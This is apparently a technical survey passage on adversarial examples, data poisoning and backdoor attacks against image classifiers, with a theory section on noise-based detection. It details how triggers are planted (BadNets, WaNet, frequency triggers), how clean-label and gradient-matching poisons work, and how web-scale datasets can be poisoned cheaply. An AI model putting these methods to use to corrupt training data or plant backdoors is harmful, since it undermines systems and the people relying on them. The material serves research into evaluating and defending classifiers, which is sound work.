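The problem with the loss appears in the cat example if all the logits are multiplied by 100, to 400, 200 and 100. Every label stays the same, but the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10, where dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again. Researchers call the effect gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) explains that such a defence hides the gradients without fixing the underlying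 weakness.

Croce and Hein's solution was a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the logit of the correct class y minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest logits overall. The cat picture has a DLR of −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this value. The DLR becomes positive when another class has a higher logit than y.

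They also automated the step size. Their version of PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with large steps to explore the allowed region. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. AutoAttack combines two forms of APGD with two existing attacks:

- APGD with the usual training loss.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run against nine different wrong labels.
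- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for a small perturbation that crosses the boundary, also run against nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and the classifier fails on that image if any of them succeeds. The user chooses only the norm and the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

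These results explain much of AutoAttack's appeal. Authors could no longer make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly, and readers could compare papers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and mix of attacks. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its test, is the most widely used ranking of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

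Even defended classifiers still misclassify many attacked images. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten defended CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, whose listed accuracies under attack ranged from 43.21% to 70.69% at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy is much lower at larger budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained with one defence had an average accuracy under AutoAttack of 44.8% at 8/255, 19.6% at 16/255 and 7.9% at 32/255.

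A fixed test also has drawbacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that testing at a single budget can make a classifier look robust when the attack has simply failed. Researchers don't always run the standard version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB as too weak to matter and cut the steps from 100 to 40, which raised the reported accuracies by about half a percentage point. Software can make a bigger difference. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that APGD was at or near the best possible result in its original code but performed far worse in ART, a popular library of attacks.

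AutoAttack is a fixed attack in detection research because all four of its parts target only the classifier, not the detector. The parts would leave different traces, but on an undefended network APGD alone is likely to fool the classifier on nearly every image. Testing a detector on "AutoAttack images" may therefore cover little except PGD-style noise and confident errors. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and never claimed that it was the strongest possible attack.

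### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot compute the target's gradient trains or downloads a substitute network, uses its gradient to make adversarial examples and submits them to the target. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a phone app that classified what its camera saw. When they held up printed adversarial images made for a different network, the app misclassified them.

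The success of an attack made on a substitute network depends heavily on how similar the substitute is to the target. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A seven-step PGD attack on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Images made by the same attack on a separately trained copy, with the same design and adversarial training, reduced it to 64.2%. When the substitute had the same design but ordinary training, accuracy fell only to 86.0%.

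Transferred perturbations look like others made by the same method, but an attacker will often need a larger perturbation budget, because a perturbation that only just crosses the substitute's boundary may not reach the target's. The target's outputs are less predictable than in a direct attack, because the search doesn't control how far past the target's boundary the image lands. Transfer could also affect noise probing. If confident errors are fragile because the attack fitted them closely to one network and one image, a perturbation that works on several networks may well be less fragile.

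### Attacks that learn from queries

Some attackers can send images to the target classifier and see its outputs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores from attacks that use only its predicted labels.

Square Attack uses the classifier's output scores to guide a random search. It starts by adding coloured stripes to the image, within the perturbation budget, and then repeatedly changes the perturbation inside a randomly chosen square. It keeps a change if the correct label's score falls relative to the others, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Gradient masking doesn't affect the attack because it doesn't use gradients, which is why it is useful in AutoAttack.

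Square Attack adds stripes and blocks of constant colour, which look different from the fine-grained noise of gradient attacks such as PGD. Most values are at the edge of the perturbation budget, and there are sharp lines where the blocks meet. A residual detector trained only on PGD could miss this pattern, but one designed to detect straight edges should find it easily. The attack can stop at the first wrong label, so many of its images probably end up close to the decision boundary.

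In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, and so can't tell whether a small change helped if the label stays the same. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with an image that already has the wrong label, such as a picture of something else, and moving it towards the original. Each step combines a random sideways movement with a small movement towards the original, and the attack rejects any step that restores the correct label. The image moves along the decision boundary as the perturbation shrinks.

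HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it estimates which direction leads away from the correct class. At a point on the boundary, it tests many small random perturbations and records which ones produce the wrong label. It then flips the sign of those that produce the correct label and averages them all to estimate the direction. The attack takes a step that way, then moves back towards the original image until it reaches the boundary again. Noise-based detectors also use random noise to probe the classifier.

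Both attacks finish very close to the boundary, so their images should be sensitive to noise in the same way as DeepFool's. If the attacker runs out of queries early, the perturbation will still be fairly large and may contain visible remains of the starting picture. Query attacks also send the target hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures. A system that records its inputs could detect this pattern, but a detector that examines each image separately cannot.

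### Universal perturbations

Most attacks calculate a new perturbation for each image, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the classifier's label for most images it is added to. To build one, the attacker typically goes through a collection of images. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the attacker adds the smallest change that makes it work on that image, while keeping the whole pattern within the perturbation budget. Because the pattern is calculated in advance, the attacker only has to add it to a new image at the time of the attack and needs no access to the target then.

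The pattern covers the whole image and often has a visible texture when amplified. Its main weakness is that it is repeated across images. A defender who suspects such an attack can average the noise residuals of many incoming images, though not of a single one, which largely cancels out the contents of the pictures and leaves the shared pattern. Because the pattern has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, it cannot depend on the exact pixel values of any one of them, so it may survive added noise better than a perturbation made for one image.

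### One-pixel and other sparse attacks

Sparse attacks limit the number of pixels that change but allow each one to change a great deal. An early example, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), uses gradients to find the most influential pixels and changes them a few at a time until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner instead begin with a perturbation of the whole image, restore the pixel that contributes least, and repeat the search with the remaining pixels until the attack can no longer succeed with fewer changed pixels.

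On CIFAR-10, changing an average of 13 of the 1,024 pixels was enough to get a randomly chosen label. On ImageNet, changing 48 of about 89,400 pixels was enough to get some wrong label, while a randomly chosen one took 410. The one-pixel attack changes only a single pixel. It usually works from the classifier's scores, trying many combinations of position and colour and refining the most promising. It fails on many images, but is more likely to succeed on small ones, where one pixel makes up more of the input. *Adversarial Frontiers* mentions a more recent tool, Sparse-AA, which applies AutoAttack's idea of a fixed set of attacks to changes to only a few pixels.

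Sparse attacks leave a few pixels whose colours clash with their surroundings. Carlini and Wagner describe their sparse attacks on handwritten digits as noticeable. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours would remove many of these pixels, so they would stand out in the noise residual. A detector that averages the residual over the whole picture could still miss them, since 48 pixels are about 0.05% of an ImageNet image. As before, the classifier's outputs depend on the attack's stopping rule, and a search for the fewest possible pixels tends to end near the decision boundary.

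### Patches

A patch attack covers part of the picture with a conspicuous pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker optimises the pattern over many pictures, positions, sizes and angles so that it works wherever it appears. The attacker can then print the patch and place it in front of a camera without altering the image file, as with the glasses frames and road-sign stickers mentioned earlier.

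Akhtar and colleagues point out that the usual definition of an attack, which limits the size of the perturbation, does not cover patches. Their broader definition requires only that people would still put the attacked image in the correct class. A patch meets this condition because people ignore it.

Adding faint noise to a patched image is unlikely to have much effect. The patch has strong contrasts, and the attacker has made sure it survives changes in angle, lighting and printing. The classifier's outputs may also be very stable, since the patch can dominate the rest of the image. A residual detector would find a small region that is much busier than its surroundings, but many harmless things, such as logos, posters and patterned shirts, also create busy regions.

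### Rotations and warps

Spatial attacks move pixels instead of recolouring them. The simplest ones rotate or shift the picture slightly, trying a range of angles and distances until the classifier makes a mistake. More elaborate ones use gradients to choose a small movement for each pixel, which bends the picture slightly.

A norm-based budget is of little use here because shifting an image by one pixel can change the values along a sharp black-and-white edge from 0 to 1. This change far exceeds the usual L∞ budget, yet hardly anyone would notice the shift.

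Spatial attacks rotate or bend an image rather than adding noise to it. This replaces each pixel value with an average of neighbouring ones, which smooths the picture slightly and may weaken its noise residual. A rotated picture may also have blank corners, unless the attacker crops them. But straightening, cropping and resizing leave much the same traces, and people edit photographs in these ways all the time. The classifier's outputs may also reveal little. A simple rotation isn't finely matched to particular pixel values, so adding noise may affect the image much as it affects any clean picture that the classifier gets wrong.

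### Images made or altered by generative models

A generative model is a network that produces new pictures resembling those it was trained on. Many build a picture from a short list of numbers, and small changes to the list alter features such as pose, colour or background. An attacker can search for a list that produces a picture people would call a cat but the classifier would call something else. An attacker can also use a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. The attacker starts from pure noise or a partly noised photograph and steers each stage towards the wrong label.

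Akhtar and colleagues call such attacks unrestricted because they can replace the original picture. Without an original, there is no perturbation to measure, so a limit on its size can't apply. When the attacker edits a real photograph instead, the changes may be large but look natural, such as a different fur texture or softer light.

A residual detector might detect missing camera grain or patterns typical of the generator, but that would show only that software made the picture, which is also true of many harmless images. A purification program trained to restore natural-looking pictures is unlikely to change much in one that already looks natural. The result of noise probing will depend on how far the attacker has pushed the image past the decision boundary and on whether the misleading features are fine details or large shapes that survive the noise.

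## How poisoning and backdoor attacks work

A poisoning attacker alters the training data and then has to wait for somebody to train a network on it. The attacker usually doesn't know the network's starting weights or the order in which it will process the images, so the result is harder to control than in an evasion attack.

Some poisoning attacks lower accuracy across the board, some make the classifier misread one chosen picture, and some plant a backdoor.

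### Lowering overall accuracy

Label flipping is the simplest method. The attacker changes the labels but not the pictures, so that photographs of cats enter the training set labelled as dogs. Training then moves the boundary between the two classes to fit the wrong labels. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes modern networks as extremely resilient to random label errors, but not to small amounts of deliberately chosen bad data.

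Anyone who checks the images can spot a flipped label, and ordinary testing reveals a general loss of accuracy. Flipping can also make the network misclassify one chosen image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker who controls the labels can add that image to the training data with the wrong label and let the network memorise it.

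"Unlearnable" images keep their correct labels and carry faint noise that stops a network from learning useful features. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed them as protection for people who don't want companies to train on their photographs. The method exploits the fact that networks learn from their errors. If an image already has a loss close to zero, it barely changes the weights. The noise therefore does the opposite of an evasion attack and makes the correct label easier to predict:

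minimise over θ and δ: L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the noise and y for the correct label. The program alternates between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the noise to reduce the loss further. A network later trained on these images learns to rely on the noise, which is missing from ordinary test images.

Adding noise with a budget of 8/255 to every CIFAR-10 training image reduced accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to 20% when each image had its own noise, and to 16% when all images in a class shared one pattern. Random guessing would give 10%. But when a fifth of the training images stayed clean, accuracy was about 87%, slightly better than the 84% from training on the clean fifth alone.

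This makes the method a poor way to sabotage a classifier unless the attacker controls nearly all the data. It works better for protecting a few people from face recognition. In a test with 50 protected people among more than 10,000, the network recognised 16% of the protected people's clean photographs and 86% of everyone else's.

Adversarial training weakens the protection. Huang and colleagues report that it brought CIFAR-10 accuracy back to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that an evasion attack on a protected image can still raise its loss considerably, which gives the network something to learn from. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even under such an attack.

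### Causing one chosen image to be misread

Shafahi and colleagues wanted a classifier to misread a particular photograph without any control over labels. Suppose the attacker wants it to call a certain fish a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an altered version, p, that the network represents almost exactly as it represents the fish, t:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

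The function f gives the image's features, which are the outputs of the layer just before the logits. The first term pulls the altered image's features towards those of the fish, which is why the attack is called feature collision. The second term keeps the altered image's pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person labelling the altered image sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". To fit that label, training moves the decision boundary until the altered image is on the dog side, and the fish tends to end up there too because its features are nearly the same.

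Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on transfer learning, in which a developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network. They used 1,801 training images, one of them poisoned, and repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets. Every attack succeeded, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Limiting the change to two brightness levels per value did not affect the success rate. However, the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

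A single poisoned image failed when training could change all the layers. The early layers adjusted to move the poisoned image's features back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images made from different photographs and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, this made a network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The 50 images are only about 0.1% of the training set, but a 30% overlay changes an image much more than a shift of two brightness levels does.

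Gradient matching copies the effect that a mislabelled target would have on training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, start from the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which determines how training changes them. The attacker calculates the gradient that would teach the network to call the fish a dog, then perturbs some correctly labelled dog photographs until their combined gradient points in the same direction:

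minimise 1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

The value is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. When they point the same way, learning from the altered dogs also teaches the network the wrong label for the fish, which never appears in the training set. The labels look right because the budget keeps each altered photograph close to the original.

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the training images, or more than 500 pictures, with a budget of 8/255. A network trained from scratch on these images misclassified the target in 80% of trials. They also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose internal workings they could not see, with 0.1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 32/255. The wrong label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all five.

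### Planting a backdoor

The best-known backdoor uses a visible patch. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. A dishonest trainer copies some training images, adds a small pattern to each copy and gives the copies the wrong label. The network learns the ordinary task from the clean images and learns from the copies to associate the pattern with the wrong label.

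For handwritten digits, one bright pixel in a corner was enough to trigger the backdoor. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images had the pattern, and accuracy on clean digits hardly changed. For road signs, Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a sticky note. The network misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs with any of these on them. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck to it.

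Later attacks made the trigger harder to see. A blended trigger is a faint second image laid over the whole picture. Shafahi and colleagues cite an early version that needed only about 50 poisoned images. Other attacks add wavy stripes or imitate reflections in glass.

The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a single fixed, smooth distortion that moves existing pixels slightly without adding any content. The attacker controls the training, distorts 10% of the images and relabels them. At first the network learned small pixel artefacts left by the distortion, so Nguyen and Tran also trained it on images with other random distortions and their correct labels. The final trigger worked on 99.55% of CIFAR-10 images. In a test with human viewers, people mistook 38.6% of the distorted images for clean ones, compared with 1.4% to 8.7% for images with patch, blend, stripe or reflection triggers.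 The paper calls its trigger "imperceptible", although viewers still caught most of the distorted images.

An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and a frequency trigger changes some of these waves. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) strengthens one medium and one fine wave in the colour information, to which human eyes are less sensitive than to brightness. Converting the waves back into pixels spreads the trigger thinly over the whole image. Fine waves are the hardest to see, but smoothing removes them easily, so the attack also uses a medium one. It succeeded on 98.78% of images on average.

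A trigger that people cannot see in an image may still be obvious in its frequency spectrum. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) found that many existing triggers leave strong high-frequency artefacts that natural images lack, but it also showed how to design a trigger without them. According to *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), Wang and colleagues' trigger and one made by mixing the low-frequency components of two images are both still visible in the frequency spectrum.

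All these triggers can work with changed labels, but a careful reviewer might notice the changes. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) examines two clean-label alternatives. One applies an evasion attack to correctly labelled images before adding the patch. The other, the hidden-trigger backdoor, uses feature collision to give an ordinary-looking image the features of a patched one, so the patch appears only in the test image.

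### The noise each attack leaves

| Attack | In the training images | In the test image | In the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | None, only wrong labels | None | Boundary fitted to wrong labels |
| Unlearnable images | Faint noise over each treated image | None | Reliance on the noise, low accuracy on clean images |
| Feature collision | Faint noise, sometimes with an overlay of the target | None | Shifted boundary or altered features |
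| Gradient matching | Faint noise on a small share of images | None | Wrong label for the target, little other change |
| Patch backdoor | Visible patch | The same patch | Filters or neurons that respond to the patch |
| Blended backdoor | Faint overlay | The same overlay | Learned response to the overlay |
| Warped backdoor | No added pattern, but small traces of resampling | The same traces | Learned response to one distortion |
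| Frequency backdoor | Faint ripple over the image | The same ripple | Learned response to the ripple |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Faint noise, no patch | Visible patch | Learned response to the patch |

The evidence for the last column is strongest for patches and feature collision. Gu and colleagues found filters in their digit network that were dedicated to the trigger, and groups of neurons in their road-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Shafahi and colleagues found that one poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees in transfer learning. When every layer could change, the boundary hardly moved because the target's features shifted instead. For the other backdoors, the column lists what the network has to learn for the attack to work.

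A trigger also differs from the perturbations used in common evasion attacks, which random noise often disrupts. The network has learned to respond to the trigger across many images, so the wrong label may well be more stable under added noise than a correct one.

### How much data the attacker needs

The amounts of poisoned data above range from one image to the entire training set, but the poisoned share does not reliably indicate how hard an attack is. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend.

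They also recreated the original tests of four clean-label attacks, then ran the attacks under common rules, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and randomly chosen targets. In the transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10, 25 of the 2,500 training images were poisoned. In the tests that trained models from scratch, the attacker could alter 500 images, or 1% of the data. The table gives success rates.

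| Attack | Original set-up | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

Convex polytope is a variant of feature collision that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. Gradient matching, which was tested only on models trained from scratch, succeeded 26% of the time, much more often than any of these attacks.

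Several details of the original tests had helped the attackers. With a more common training algorithm and random crops and flips of the training images, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%. Flipping the target image horizontally reduced it to 7%, which suggests the attack may not work well on physical objects seen from different angles. Some supposedly clean poisons were also visibly distorted, including an image of a cat that was unrecognisable.

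An attacker can plan for some of these obstacles. In a CIFAR-10 test by Geiping and colleagues, random crops and flips during training cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%, but simulating them while making the poisons raised it to 91.25%. The low rates in the table are weak evidence about attacks that add a patch and change the label, because the benchmark did not include them. Those attacks give the network a much simpler pattern to learn.

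### Getting poisoned images into a training set

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

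The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of the data. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, a model that links images with text misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. The attacker could not change the captions, but could pick addresses whose captions already contained the desired label. Nobody inspects most of these images, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise them. An unaltered photograph under the wrong caption works like a flipped label and contains no added noise.

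Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already done this. They searched two collections for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. They found only one, whose new owner was showing advertisements.

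## Theory: why noise can reveal a perturbation, and what limits any detector

Noise probing assumes that random noise affects an attacked image differently from a clean one. In a linear classifier, the same noise shifts the scores of both images by the same amounts. The method therefore has to rely on attacks that stop close to the decision boundary or on the nonlinearity of deep networks. A separate theorem limits every detector, whether or not it uses noise, by showing that detecting all perturbations up to a given size is about as hard as classifying correctly under perturbations half that size.

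### Noise in a linear classifier

A weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, like the one used earlier to explain FGSM, can separate two classes:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

Suppose a linear classifier scores a 32×32 colour image by multiplying each of its 3,072 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the score by 0.96, whereas changing each value by 8/255 in a random direction typically shifts it by about 0.017.

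The gap comes from the way 3,072 small shifts combine. The attacker's shifts all move the score in the same direction, so their total effect grows in proportion to their number. When the shifts are random and independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of their number. This gives the attacker an advantage of a factor of √3072, or about 55. To typically move the score by 0.96, noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74, which is larger than the full range of 1 from black to white.

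A detector adds its noise η to an image that may already contain a perturbation δ. The score then splits into three parts:

s(x + δ + η) = s(x) + w·δ + w·η

The last part, the weighted sum of the noise, averages zero and does not depend on δ. Noise therefore cannot undo the attack, and the change in score it causes cannot reveal the attack. Noise can reveal only how close the score is to zero. If an attack stops when the score is 0.01 past the boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 changes the label of about 28% of the copies. If the attack continues to 0.05, this share drops to 0.2%. In a linear classifier, noise probing could catch attacks like DeepFool, which stop at the boundary, but would miss most confident errors.

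### How far this carries over to deep networks

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial changes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) then proved that the square-root factor also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is flat enough. If an image with d values lies at distance r from the boundary, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d · r long to alter the label. The exact length varies a good deal because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

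They measure flatness by fitting the largest ball they can against the boundary from either side. The ball is smaller where the boundary bends more sharply, and infinitely large if the boundary is flat. For purely random noise on CIFAR-10, their proof has a demanding condition, that the smallest such ball have a radius at least 15,000 times the image's distance to the boundary. Because curvature is hard to calculate in so many dimensions, they instead drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where boundaries with different classes met.

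The proof also covers an attacker who finds the best perturbation within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. The factor becomes √(d/m), so an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length. Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on four combinations of network and image collection, with 1,000 images each. At 1% of the dimensions, the average perturbation was 4% to 10% longer than predicted. Even 1% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 31 dimensions, so the test did not cover a single random direction and supports the factor for pure noise only indirectly. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to sparse noise, rounding noise and correlated Gaussian noise, and reports that its bounds accurately predict the behaviour of deep networks.

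The mixed case shows that a small perturbation need not look random, which matters for residual detectors. One demonstration in the 2016 paper used a perturbation made entirely of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various places and sizes. The network labelled the result a pineapple, although the picture looked unchanged.

### From errors under noise to the nearest error

The same geometry links an error rate that is easy to measure with a distance that is hard to measure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from an image at distance r from a flat boundary and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, and this part is a single random number with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy lands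 on the wrong side if that number exceeds r. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is about 0.23 away from the image. The noise has a component in each of the 3072 dimensions, so its typical length is σ√3072, or about 5.5. A 1% error rate under this noise therefore implies an error about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy.

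This half-space model assumes that the boundary is flat, that everything beyond it is an error and that noise never changes the correct label, and it ignores the limits on valid pixel values. It still describes real networks fairly well. For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured the noise strength that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted, and a network trained the same way on handwritten digits did not follow the predicted pattern at all.

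The model can also miss the nearest boundary. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda were classified as "miniature poodle" at a noise strength of 0.08. The formula estimates that the "miniature poodle" boundary is 0.246 away, and PGD found an error at 0.189. But another attack changed the label to "indri" at a distance of only 0.024.

A related result holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where μ is the error rate on noisy copies. This bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. For half the copies at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 away from any error, the error rate would have to be below about one in 3.5 million. Training on noisy images leaves the error rate far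 above that. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of strength 0.15 labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

We should therefore expect any classifier that makes ordinary mistakes under noise to also make errors near the clean image. This is discouraging for detection, because in the slices that Ford and colleagues drew, an error found by PGD differed from other errors only in being closer to the clean image.

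### The adversarial cone

If boundaries were equally flat around clean and attacked images, noise probing would do badly against PGD. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that the average L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for attacked ones. At those distances, with noise of strength 0.1, the half-space formula predicts label changes in about 0.35% of the noisy copies of a clean image but only 0.01% of the copies of an attacked one, so a detector that looked for unstable labels would flag the clean images instead.

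Yet their detector, which tracks how noise changes the logits, caught nearly all the PGD images in their tests against a fixed attack. They attribute this to the attacked image sitting in a narrow cone of the wrong class, surrounded by the true class. Moving the image further in the direction of the attack keeps the wrong label, but moving it sideways weakens that label.

Random noise moves an image almost entirely perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each of 3,072 values has a length of about 1.66, of which typically only 0.03 lies along the attack direction. Adding noise therefore shows how wide the region of the wrong label is, but little about how far the image has gone past the boundary.

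An invented example shows how slight bends can add up. Suppose the wrong label's logit is 2 higher than the true one's, and a sideways step of length a in any direction reduces this lead by 0.5a². A step of 0.03 in one direction reduces the lead by only 0.00045, but noise of that strength moves the image in all 3,071 sideways directions at once, for a total reduction of about 1.4. Unlike the shifts in a linear classifier, these reductions do not cancel out, because a step to either side reduces the lead. The wrong label still leads by 0.6, so counting changed labels would not reveal the perturbation, but measuring the logits would show a clear shift towards the true class.

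Roth and colleagues similarly found that as they added small to moderate noise to attacked images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of the strongest alternative, but it generally did not become the highest. They also averaged the network's output over many random sideways directions, and the plot shows the attacked image surrounded by the true class. Noise may favour the true class partly because the original image is by far the nearest one. With a budget of 8/255, the attacked image was about 7.5% as far from its original as from any other image in the training or test set.

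These results seem to conflict with the flat boundaries in Ford and colleagues' slices. The choice of directions may explain part of the difference. Each of those slices ran through a noisy copy that the network had misclassified, and directions toward such copies are rare, whereas Roth and colleagues averaged over random directions.

The cone is a conjecture about the perturbations that common attacks find in common networks, and no theorem shows that every adversarial example lies in one. A search that rewards only the wrong label does not favor wide regions over narrow ones, but an attacker could look for a perturbation that keeps working under noise. Attacks also differ in how precisely they fit a single image, so evidence from PGD may not apply to patches, rotations or universal perturbations. Roth and colleagues leave open which families of networks behave this way and whether anyone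 could certify in advance that a given network does.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Some limits apply to every detector, however it works. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr considers a system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the clean image the correct label.
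- For every altered version within distance ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects every image. By the theorem, anyone who has a system that meets the conditions can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share of images.

The new classifier first runs the original system. If the system gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label. (If there is none, it guesses.)

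Suppose the original system is robust at ε on a clean image x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x′.

1. If the system accepts x′, the label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x.
2. If the system rejects x′, the search will find at least one acceptable image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts x.
3. The search may find a different image, x″, first. It is within ε/2 of x′, which is within ε/2 of x, so x″ is at most ε from x. The system accepts x″ and is robust at that distance, so its label is correct too.

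With ε = 8/255, the attacker can change each value by up to four brightness levels and the search by up to four more, so the total never exceeds the eight levels that the original system can handle. The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

A similar argument works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector for distance ε by rejecting any image if the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2 of it. This lowers accuracy on clean images, because the detector also rejects those that lie close to a decision boundary.

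### Checking published claims

Readers can use the theorem to judge a detection result. Tramèr imagines a paper that claims 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a system that may reject images. This claim, which many readers would find believable, implies that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier available without extra training data achieved about 79% at 4/255.

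He applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary misclassifications from 100%. This underestimates the claim, because it can count one image more than once. One detector had a false alarm rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks, and its classifier had an ordinary error rate of 5%, which leaves at least 56%. The claim was for an L2 budget of 4, and the best classifier he knew of reached 10% at half that budget.

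Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any then known. The table gives some of the comparisons.

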